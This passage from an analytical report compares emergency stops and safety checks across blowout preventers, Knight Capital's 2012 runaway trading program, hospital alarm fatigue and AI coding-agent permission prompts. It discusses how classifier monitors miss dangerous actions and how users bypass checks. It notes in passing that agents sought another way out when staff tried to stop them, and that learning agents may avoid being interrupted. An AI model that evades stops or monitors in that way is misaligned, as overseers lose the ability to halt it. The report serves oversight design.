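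After that first seabed test, the section sets no interval for repeating the deadman test, although the regulator may order more. A battery that runs down later, as the blue pod's probably did, could therefore go unnoticed unless the operator monitors it. The ram can also close with only one pod working, so a test that checks only whether the ram closes can miss a failure in the other pod. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board warned in 2014 that new function tests could still miss the faults it had found. The rules have become stricter since then, but any test that checks only for closure still has this weakness. Closing the ram on an empty bore also doesn't show that it can cut a buckled pipe.

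Periodically taking the preventer apart for inspection can reveal some faults that these tests miss. Section 250.739 requires a major inspection of its components every five years and allows operators to do this in phases. In the example above, shortening the overhaul interval from ten years to five brought the device back just inside the SIL 2 band.

The rules also require independent third parties to certify or verify some of the equipment. Operators currently submit these firms' qualifications to BSEE for evaluation. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026) would let operators keep the qualifications on file and show them on request. BSEE expects no loss of oversight because it could still ask for them. But it might not ask unless it had a reason to, just as nobody at Buncefield asked about the padlock.

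### Fourteen days or twenty-one

The argument over how often to pressure test blowout preventers predates the accident. In January 1997 the regulator at the time allowed intervals of up to 14 days. The Federal Register (1997) cites a study that found no statistical difference in failure rates between preventers tested within 7 days and those tested after 8 to 14 days. This doesn't prove that the rates were the same, since a small sample can hide a real difference.

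The industry wanted an even longer interval between pressure tests. Grabaskas, Lindley and colleagues (2019), in *Examination of Blowout Preventer Pressure Test Frequency*, a study for BSEE by Argonne National Laboratory, point out that the 14-day rule conflicted with the industry's own 21-day standard. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the trade body that publishes the standard, argues that frequent pressure tests fatigue the preventer's rubber parts and make it less reliable. It also cites experience with 21-day tests around the world and supports keeping function tests weekly. Its members have an obvious interest in the longer interval, which would cut pressure tests from about 26 a year to 17.

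The fact that tests cause wear is not enough to justify testing less often. If the next test always finds the damage, a seal is disabled for the same share of its life at either interval, because a longer interval means fewer but longer failures. The same is true of errors in restoring a device after a test. A longer interval also leaves failures from other causes hidden for longer, which makes the preventer less reliable overall. On this reasoning, wear favours the longer interval only if the tests leave damage that later tests miss, or if repeated tests make the rubber deteriorate at an accelerating rate. Either is possible with rubber, but the industry would have to show it. Pulling the preventer up also has its own drawbacks, and fewer repairs would mean fewer occasions to do so.

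The regulator, BSEE, adopted the industry standard in *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2016) but kept the 14-day limit. The rule's general aim was to put the recommendations of the Deepwater Horizon investigations into practice. In 2019 BSEE added the option of a 21-day interval. The Interior Department's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019) justified that year's revisions as removing unnecessary burdens while maintaining safety.

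Environmental groups sued over the revisions as a whole in June 2019. They alleged that the regulator had disregarded the evidence behind the 2016 rule and failed to consider the harm to safety, according to Harvard Law School's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*. Under the longer test interval, a seal that fails just after a test can stay broken for nearly three weeks instead of two.

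By 2023 the Interior Department was saying that the 2019 rule had weakened certain safety provisions, and it presented a new rule as strengthening testing and performance requirements. But the new rule kept the 21-day option. To use it, an operator must have an approved plan for monitoring the preventer's condition, with continuous sensor readings, an analysis of how failures spread, a system for tracking recurring problems, and quarterly reports to BSEE. An operator with approval may also function-test the shear rams every 21 days instead of every 14.

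This exchange could improve safety, depending on what the sensors cover. Pressure tests at any interval would have missed the miswired valve and the drained battery. Continuous monitoring of battery voltage could have revealed the blue pod's condition within days. But if the plan covers only the parts that crews use every week, the operator gives up some assurance about the seals and learns nothing new about the deadman.

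### Testing and inspection

Operators must give BSEE 72 hours' notice of the tests before installation, the first test on the seabed, and any test that cuts pipe, so that BSEE staff can watch. BSEE also inspects rigs. The routine weekly and fortnightly tests don't require notice, so outside scrutiny is heaviest when a preventer goes into service. In February 2026 BSEE proposed giving operators 120 days instead of 90 to begin analysing an equipment failure.

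| Question | Arrangement for blowout preventers on the US seabed |
|---|---|
| Who tests the device? | The well's operator or the contractor doing the work |
| How often? | Function tests every 7 days (shear rams 14); pressure tests every 14 days (blind shear rams 30), or 21 with approval; the deadman before installation and at the first seabed test |
| Who inspects independently? | BSEE, which may witness the main tests, and independent third parties for some equipment |
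| What happens when a test fails? | The operator corrects the problem and retests the affected part; an investigation of an equipment failure must begin within 90 days under the 2023 rule |

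## Knight Capital, 2012: stopping a faulty trading program

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the US broker Knight Capital traded shares for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight had no automatic stop for this program, unlike Buncefield and the Deepwater Horizon, where an automatic emergency stop existed but had hidden faults. Knight's staff tried to repair the software while it went on trading.

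The fullest account is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### Eight servers and an old function

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part.

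The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To activate the new function, programmers reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. An order marked "yes" therefore started Power Peg on any server that lacked the new code.

Power Peg originally counted the shares already traded and stopped sending orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg, so nobody noticed that it would no longer stop on its own.

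From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody checked it. Installing code in stages can expose errors while they are still small, but it presumably could not expose this one, because flagged orders arrived only when the exchange's programme began.

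### From the first e-mail to the last order

At about 8:01 on 1 August, pre-market orders began to trigger automatic e-mails that referred to SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff had received 97 of them by the market's opening at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Staff had almost an hour and a half before the opening to act, and the e-mails identified the right function, but a reader would still have had to work out why a function abandoned nine years earlier was producing errors.

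When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to the exchanges regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router, SMARS. From 212 customer orders, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74.

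Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened. The account holding them also held trades from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Their main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the applicable limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.

The technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. Undoing the latest change is a common first response to a software fault because it restores a version that used to work, but the old version here had worked only because no order carried the flag.

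The SEC does not say when Knight made this attempt, so it is unknown how much of the loss it caused. The attempt failed because Knight had misdiagnosed the fault. Cutting the router's connection to the exchanges would have stopped the orders whichever server was sending them.

### A limit, a stop and someone to use it

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but exceeding it did not block orders. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. At that morning's average rate, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, triggered when losses or profits went beyond set limits, but it had not linked the router to anything similar.

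A firm-wide limit would have to be much higher than $2 million to allow normal business. The table shows what different example limits might have achieved if the positions and the loss had both grown evenly over the 45 minutes. The last two rows show a manual pause and the actual outcome.

| Stop | Time after the opening | Unwanted positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic limit of $100 million | 41 seconds | $0.1 billion | $7 million |
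| Automatic limit of $500 million | 3 minutes 23 seconds | $0.5 billion | $35 million |
| Automatic limit of $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $1 billion | $69 million |
| Pause by hand after 30 minutes | 30 minutes | $4.4 billion | $307 million |
| No stop until the orders ended | About 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The times are rough because the positions probably grew faster after the failed repair, but even a generous limit would have prevented most of the loss. The fourth row applies the 30 minutes that OpenAI now allows its staff to establish that an alarm is false. That would have been far too long at Knight, so the time allowed for diagnosis has to depend on how quickly the damage grows.

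The SEC also found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when the router itself behaved abnormally, and no control that compared the orders leaving it with those coming in. Such a comparison can reveal thousands of trades for one small order, which is reason enough to stop the router even if nobody knows about Power Peg.

Staff also had no written procedure for serious incidents. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without it, an engineer who disconnects the system takes a personal risk. SMARS carried about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, and a needless disconnection would have left customers' orders unfilled. But each five minutes of delay cost about $51 million on average. Salem's revised procedure gave its reactor operators this kind of guidance in advance.

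An earlier incident could have prompted such a review. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million, about what Knight lost every 44 seconds during the failure on 1 August 2012. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

### Completed trades mostly stand

Stopping the orders did not get rid of the positions. The exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, and only those at prices at least 30% above or below the opening price, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). The exchange's notice, which NPR (2012) quoted, covered trades between 9:30 and 10:15.

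The rest of the trades stood because other investors had bought and sold in good faith and may already have traded again. Knight had to sell the shares it had bought, and Popper (2012) reported that the firm first estimated its loss at $440 million.

The exchanges had their own circuit breakers, which halted trading in individual stocks whose prices had moved sharply. CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's note, quotes the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, crediting these recently adopted breakers and clear rules on cancelling trades with limiting the impact. The breakers were independent of Knight's software, so its fault could not disable them, but they responded to prices and could not detect that one firm was accumulating billions of dollars in shares.

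### The American rule and its yearly certificate

The law already covered such controls at the time of Knight's failure, because the SEC had adopted a rule on them in November 2010. The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject orders exceeding set credit or capital limits, both for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also reject orders of an unreasonable price or size and those that appear to be duplicates.

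These limits are interlocks rather than emergency stops, and the rule does not mention a manual stop. The SEC still treated the lack of guidance on disconnection as a violation of the rule's general duty to manage the risks of market access.

The financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that only the broker may adjust them in real time. The broker may use software from an exchange or another outside supplier, but the supplier must be independent of the customer whose trading the software limits. Otherwise, the customer could raise the limit to trade more.

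The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. It stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed.

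Correct wording in the certificate would not have helped, because staff had based their reviews on a list of existing controls and confirmed only that these worked as intended. They had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that the monitoring tool could not block an order. Every control on the list could therefore pass even if the most important one was missing from it.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, certify that it had carried out the recommendations, and examine them again within 180 days.

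### The European "kill functionality"

The European Union explicitly requires an emergency stop, which it calls "kill functionality". Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, which is the trading equivalent of the inventory that OpenAI lacked in July 2026.

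Cancelling unexecuted orders at Knight would not have reversed any of the 4 million completed trades, and the router could have sent new orders a moment later. The regulation therefore also requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or trading system, a policy on when to use the kill functionality, and plans for managing the positions that remain. Compliance staff must always be able to reach someone with access to the kill functionality.

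Another provision, which fits Knight's fault more closely, requires the trading system to be disabled automatically after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on. Like the latch on an emergency stop button, this prevents the software from resuming by itself. The safeguard works only if the number is low enough, and each firm chooses its own.

Firms must test each year that their systems and controls, including the kill functionality, can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Such a test might have revealed that Knight's monitoring tool fell behind in heavy trading, although a runaway program can exceed twice the normal peak.

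The stress tests must not affect the live trading environment, which protects the market but limits what the tests can detect. Knight's fault was that one live server differed from the other seven, so a test system with the new code correctly installed on every server would have passed. Firms also need to check that their live servers match the version they tested.

The article on kill functionality does not require the kill function to run separately from the trading system. If a firm sends cancellations through the same router that has failed, they may never reach the exchange. Firms can avoid this by using a separate connection or by arranging for the exchange to cancel the orders.

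### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

A trading program is easier to stop than an AI agent in one important respect. Its orders reach the market through a small number of known connections, so blocking those connections works whatever has gone wrong inside the program. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that many firms put their limits at this point. An agent with general software tools may have many more connections to outside systems, and its actions can continue after it is shut down.

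Power Peg also did not react to what staff did. Unlike OpenAI's agents in July 2026, it did not look for another way out, and its behaviour changed only when somebody changed the servers. The difference is one of degree, since some trading programs now have components that learn from data. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), says that firms should consider new tests after retraining these components. It also says that trading algorithms must be testable and controllable, a condition that general-purpose agents may not meet.

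Limits are also unusually convenient to set in money, because a firm can add up its positions in dollars within seconds and block the next order. No single number measures the harm an AI agent might do with a password or an administrator account. An operator can still limit spending, the number of actions or the number of new accounts, but each limit covers only part of the risk.

The lesson from Knight that applies best to AI systems is to disconnect the system before looking for the fault. If anything, this matters more for agents, whose behaviour is harder to diagnose than a missing software update.

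### Supervision of trading controls

Firms in both the United States and the EU test their own controls. In the United States, the chief executive's certificate is based on these periodic tests, according to *Market Access Rule*, a page from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers under the SEC. In the EU, a firm's risk management function writes a yearly validation report, which internal audit checks if the firm has such a department.

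In 2024, European regulators examined the limits that firms apply before sending orders. ESMA reported that most firms had built these limits into their trading, but that their implementation and governance were "not always robust". Its briefing makes a non-binding recommendation to consider a new test whenever a firm changes the logic of its kill switch.

The British review covered ten firms under the same technical standard. All had adequate limits on orders, but some had left whole parts of the standard out of their self-assessments. The FCA gave every firm individual feedback and, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), used attestations with two of them to make sure they improved.

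Neither the American rule nor the EU's provision on self-assessment requires a firm to stop trading until it has corrected a deficiency. The rules for Salem's breakers were stricter on this point.

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the controls? | The broker | The trading firm, with its risk management function writing the report |
| How often? | Review and certification at least once a year | Self-assessment and stress tests once a year; algorithms also before deployment and after major changes |
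| Who inspects independently? | The SEC and FINRA | National regulators, with guidance from ESMA |
| What happens when a test fails? | The broker must address the problem promptly | The firm must remedy the deficiency; the article sets no deadline |

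## Hospital alarms and AI permission prompts: what frequent use does to people

Before the market opened on the day of Knight Capital's failure, staff received 97 automatic e-mails that named the faulty function, but they generally did not read such messages. People respond less to a signal that comes often and seldom matters, so a safeguard that relies on their attention can fail even when its hardware works. Frequent operation added wear to the shutdown breakers at Salem, while frequent alarms in hospitals and permission requests in AI coding tools reduce the attention people pay to them.

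### Habituation and reasoned discounting

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to a repeated signal or request. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a basic form of learning that works without conscious awareness. The brain forms a model of the signal at the first exposure, compares later signals with it, and gives less attention to those that match. After a period without the signal, the response partly recovers.

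People may also ignore a signal because it has usually been wrong. A caretaker who has responded to forty false fire alarms has a reason to respond more slowly to the next one. This distrust depends on the alarm's record, whereas habituation can set in even if every alarm is true. Making the alarm more accurate should reduce the distrust. A night's rest or a new colour should reduce habituation but not distrust.

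In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), the share of alarms that about 90% of participants answered roughly matched the share they could expect to be true. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If one alarm in ten is true and a person answers one in ten at random, nine out of ten true alarms go unanswered. The person would do better to answer every alarm if ignoring a true one does more than ten times as much harm as answering an alarm, and otherwise to answer none.

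### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose a monitor checks the actions of an AI agent. It catches 95% of bad actions and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and one action in 10,000 is bad. Let s be the share of bad actions it catches, f the share of good actions it flags, and p the share of all actions that are bad. The share of alarms that are right is

P = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)) = 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.049995) ≈ 0.0019,

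or about one in 530. Among a million actions there are 100 bad ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 good ones, simply because there are so many of them.

Catching every bad action would hardly help, because only about one alarm in 500 would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps far more, as the table shows for a monitor that still catches 95% of bad actions.

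| Good actions wrongly flagged | Alarms per million actions | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,090 | 1 in 527 |
| 1% | 10,094 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 1,095 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 195 | 1 in 2 |

Getty, Swets and colleagues note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have this problem.

If checking an alarm takes a minute, someone using the monitor in the first row spends almost nine hours on alarms for each bad action found. That may be worth it if the bad action would delete a company's customer database. But the person must check the 527th alarm as carefully as the first, and both habituation and the reasoned discount make that harder. OpenAI's rule that staff must pause an activity unless they can show that an alert is false also depends on having few alerts. At the rate in the first row, staff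 would have 50,000 alerts to refute for every million actions.

### Hospital monitors

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports every bedside monitor alarm for all 461 patients treated in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors issued 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each bed, or one about every eight minutes.

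Four nurses with research training examined 12,671 alarms of six types that signal potentially serious heart rhythm disturbances. They compared each alarm with the patient's heart traces and, where available, blood pressure and medical records, and judged 88.8% to be false. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, all but about 12 (93%) were for episodes too short to need treatment.

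Some of the false alarms had trivial causes. A patient brushing his teeth can disturb the signal enough to trigger an alarm for a stopped heart, which sounds until somebody silences it. Staff had also left some alarm limits at unsuitable settings, and monitors kept sounding alarms for irregular rhythms that patients had all the time. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites false-alarm rates of 86% to 99.5%, so San Francisco was not unusual.

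Drew and colleagues also recount a death that the press covered widely in 2010. A monitor had sounded several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators said that alarm fatigue, the desensitization of staff by too many alarms, had contributed. Not hearing an alarm fits habituation better than a reasoned decision to discount it, because someone who makes that decision has noticed the alarm. But staff had an obvious interest in saying they didn't remember the alarms, so their accounts are weak evidence.

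The San Francisco study counted alarms and did not measure how nurses responded. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* says that a heavier alarm load probably increases alarm fatigue, but nobody has established how strong the link is, and researchers do not agree on how to measure fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses in Germany, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer.

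This result counts only slightly against habituation. A survey of 70 nurses could easily miss a moderate difference, and the nurses most troubled by alarms may have cut their hours. The survey also asked them to report on a process that, if Vance and colleagues are right, happens largely outside their awareness.

### Security warnings in the laboratory and on phones

Research on computer security warnings has measured the decline in attention directly. Vance, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains and tracked the eye movements of 15 people for about half an hour a day over five consecutive days. The participants saw 260 images a day, 160 of them security warnings. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The other half alternated between four designs, which used a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

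Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points in each warning on the first day and 7.35 by the fifth. Activity in several brain regions also fell with repetition. Both measures fell more slowly for the varied warnings. Attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to offset the overall decline.

The first experiment showed people 160 warnings a day while they lay in a scanner, which is unlike normal use, and it did not test whether they obeyed the warnings. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment, in which 102 students installed and rated apps on their own phones for three weeks. The students saw about five permission warnings each weekday. The researchers told them to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos, and warned that they could lose course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

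At first, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those who saw varying designs rejected 76%. In the study's statistical model, each additional warning lowered the odds of rejection by about 2.7% with a fixed design and 1.2% with a varying one. These small reductions accumulated because each student saw about 71 warnings.

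Students who installed a risky app came to no harm, so they may simply have learned that the warnings did not matter, as Vance and colleagues acknowledge. This could explain the 11-point fall among those who saw varying designs. It does not easily explain the 21-point gap between the groups, because changing a warning's colour does not make it more truthful. Students also rejected more risky apps after a day or more without warnings, which fits habituation. However, that result was only just statistically significant, and nearly a quarter of the original 134 students had dropped out after the first week.

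Varying the appearance of warnings slowed the decline but did not stop it, and three weeks is short compared with the years people may spend using the same software. Changing how warnings look also does not reduce the number of false alarms.

People who have stopped paying attention may not notice when a familiar message changes. In a 2013 online experiment cited by Vance and colleagues, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed users the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change at once. An AI permission prompt poses the same difficulty because its frame stays the same and the danger is in the text of the command.

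### What approval rates show about coding agents

A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, Claude Code required users by default to approve every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the operating system). A long task may involve dozens of these prompts.

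Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Neither figure proves inattention, because that depends on how many dangerous actions users refuse. If one requested action in 10,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would refuse only that one and approve the other 99.99%.

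Anthropic tested this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action. The two middle columns are calculated from Anthropic's published totals.

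| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts.

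Habituation could explain this decline, but testers may also have had reason to trust later prompts more, since every earlier one had presumably been harmless. The decline may partly reflect differences between testers, if those who got through 50 prompts were faster and less careful to begin with. Testers probably took less care than programmers do at work, because none of their own code was at stake. The 13.6% may therefore be too low for real projects, but the rate would have to be several times higher for manual approval to be a good safeguard.

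Many users also turn the prompts off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let shell commands run without asking, and most of those rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Unlike a bypass under IEC 61511, such a setting doesn't need a time limit or a substitute safeguard.

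### Worn-out attention or a different way of supervising

Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from beginners. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on millions of interactions, reports that new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the cutoffs at fewer than 50 sessions for new users and 750 for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

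Users may switch off the prompts because they have stopped reading them. Anthropic offers another explanation, that users stop reviewing every action and instead let the agent work and intervene when necessary. The rise in interruptions supports this view, because people who had stopped paying attention would have little reason to interrupt more often. Users also refuse 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, so they are willing to disagree with it. But they may reject a plan only because they want a different design, so these refusals do not show that they would notice a dangerous command.

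The interruption figures are weaker evidence than they look. An agent that does not stop for approval can do more in each turn, so there is more to interrupt. If turns become three times as long, interrupting 9% of them means fewer interruptions per action than interrupting 5% did before. Users who approve actions by hand can also stop an action by refusing it, without interrupting. Anthropic notes that part of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to their preference. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

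Researchers could help separate the two readings by following the same users over time and planting actions that look dangerous but are harmless. They would show these actions both to people who approve each step and to people who let the agent run, then record who stopped them and how quickly. If experienced users have become good supervisors, they should stop planted actions at least as often as beginners, and their interruptions should cluster around risky steps. If their attention has worn off, they will mostly interrupt after the agent has visibly gone wrong or become slow. The time users spend on each prompt would also help, especially if they took no longer over a deletion than over a harmless file listing.

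How quickly people intervene matters as much as whether they do. Even an attentive supervisor may interrupt an agent two minutes after it has deleted a database, too late to save the data. Approval before an action and interruption during it protect against different kinds of damage, so a user who stops approving actions in advance needs something else to block irreversible ones.

### Fewer prompts and automated screening

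Prompts for harmless actions are the easiest to remove. In Claude Code's auto mode, which screens actions automatically, Claude can read files and edit those in the current project without asking. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

The classifier has two stages. The first is fast, outputs only yes or no, and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The last column applies the base-rate formula, again assuming one bad action in 10,000.

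| Arrangement | Good actions blocked | Bad actions missed | Blocks that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1 in 911 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 1 in 49 |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Even then, about 48 blocks in 49 would be mistaken. This would be a serious problem if a person had to review each block, but the agent usually tries another approach instead. The tool prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, mistaken blocks alone would reach 20 after about 5,000 harmless actions.

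With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorized the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises users to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

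Other evidence favours screening, though it has limitations. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, tested the classifier with artificial attacks, some of which it kept secret from Anthropic. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after improvements. These tests did not measure how well people supervise.

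The makers of such tools also have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Cursor, which sells a competing coding tool, makes the same case for automation in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, where Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. The experiments on warnings make the claim plausible, but both companies made it while introducing a replacement for prompts.

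Adding a person behind the classifier would help little if that person were as inattentive as the testers. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only six (5.2%) of the 116 it missed. If their failures had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Some commands were apparently hard for both to recognize. Using both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

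The classifier and the agent may also misjudge the same actions if their training is similar. The version Anthropic described ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the same family as the agents it checks. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its actions from the classifier, so that neither the agent's arguments nor text planted on a website can influence its decisions, but this may not prevent errors that both models share. Screening therefore reduces the need for an emergency stop but does not replace it.

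### A control that looks and works differently

Getting used to routine messages can make people less attentive to warnings they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) reports an online experiment in which people who had grown used to a frequent, unimportant notification paid less attention to a one-time security warning and obeyed it less often. The effect depended on how similar the two looked and felt, and the researchers attribute it to habituation carrying over rather than to tiredness. A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study in which a different appearance or way of responding reduced the effect.

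People are therefore likely to pay less attention to an emergency alert if it appears in the same box as routine prompts, with the same two buttons, even if they have never seen it before. The person who has to stop an AI agent should get the alert through another channel, such as a phone call, and stop the agent with a control that has no everyday use. These experiments studied warnings, so applying their results to a stop button is an inference, but a reasonable one, because the person has to notice the alert before pressing the button.

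A separate emergency channel helps only as long as it is rarely used. If a company sends every moderately suspicious event to the emergency phone, staff will get used to those alerts too.

### Practice with planted cases

Anthropic's experiment measured attention by planting a dangerous command. Companies could do the same regularly, as a kind of proof test for reviewers. The planted command should be harmless if approved, and reviewers should learn immediately afterwards whether they caught it. One test per reviewer is too little to judge that person by, but a team's combined results soon become useful. If a team refuses 14 of 100 planted commands, its true catch rate is probably between about 9% and 22%, which is clearly too low.

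Planted cases also give people a reason to keep looking, because more of the alarms they see deserve a response. For the monitor that is right once in 527 alarms, adding one planted case for every 50 alarms would raise the share that deserve a response to about one in 47. Someone who matched their response rate to that share would still answer only about 2% of alarms. Planted cases can't make up for so many false alarms, so a company has to reduce those first. The planted cases must also resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognize them.

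### A stop that nobody has used

Keeping the emergency stop out of daily use creates the opposite risk, that people will forget how to use it or be afraid to. Suppose a company needs its emergency stop once in three years and 12 people take turns on call. Each would face a real emergency about once in 36 years, so almost nobody would learn from experience. Regular practice would probably have exposed the switch handle that came off at Salem and the unconnected stop button at Buncefield.

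Someone who has never stopped a system may hesitate out of fear, because they can only guess how long a restart will take and whether management will approve. Practice replaces some of these guesses with experience, particularly if it includes the restart. Management can help by deciding in advance that nobody will be blamed for a stop made in good faith.

Practice need not weaken people's response the way repeated alarms do. Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation from habit, in which people learn to perform an action automatically in response to a cue. A permission prompt can produce both, since people pay less attention to the text (habituation) and learn that clicking "approve" lets the work continue (habit). In a drill, people should press the stop when the alert appears, so that pressing it becomes automatic.

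Drills can go wrong if people learn to treat alerts as exercises. With two unannounced drills a year, each of the 12 people on call would get 72 practice alerts for every real one, and would be right to assume that any alert was probably a drill. The procedure should make that assumption harmless by requiring the same action for drills and real alerts, and nobody should reveal that an alert was a drill until the operator has pressed the stop.

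## Learning agents that are often interrupted

Frequent stops can change a system that learns from experience, just as frequent alarms and prompts change the people who respond to them. If stops regularly reduce an agent's reward during reinforcement learning, it may learn to avoid the situations in which people stop it.

### The robot that stays indoors

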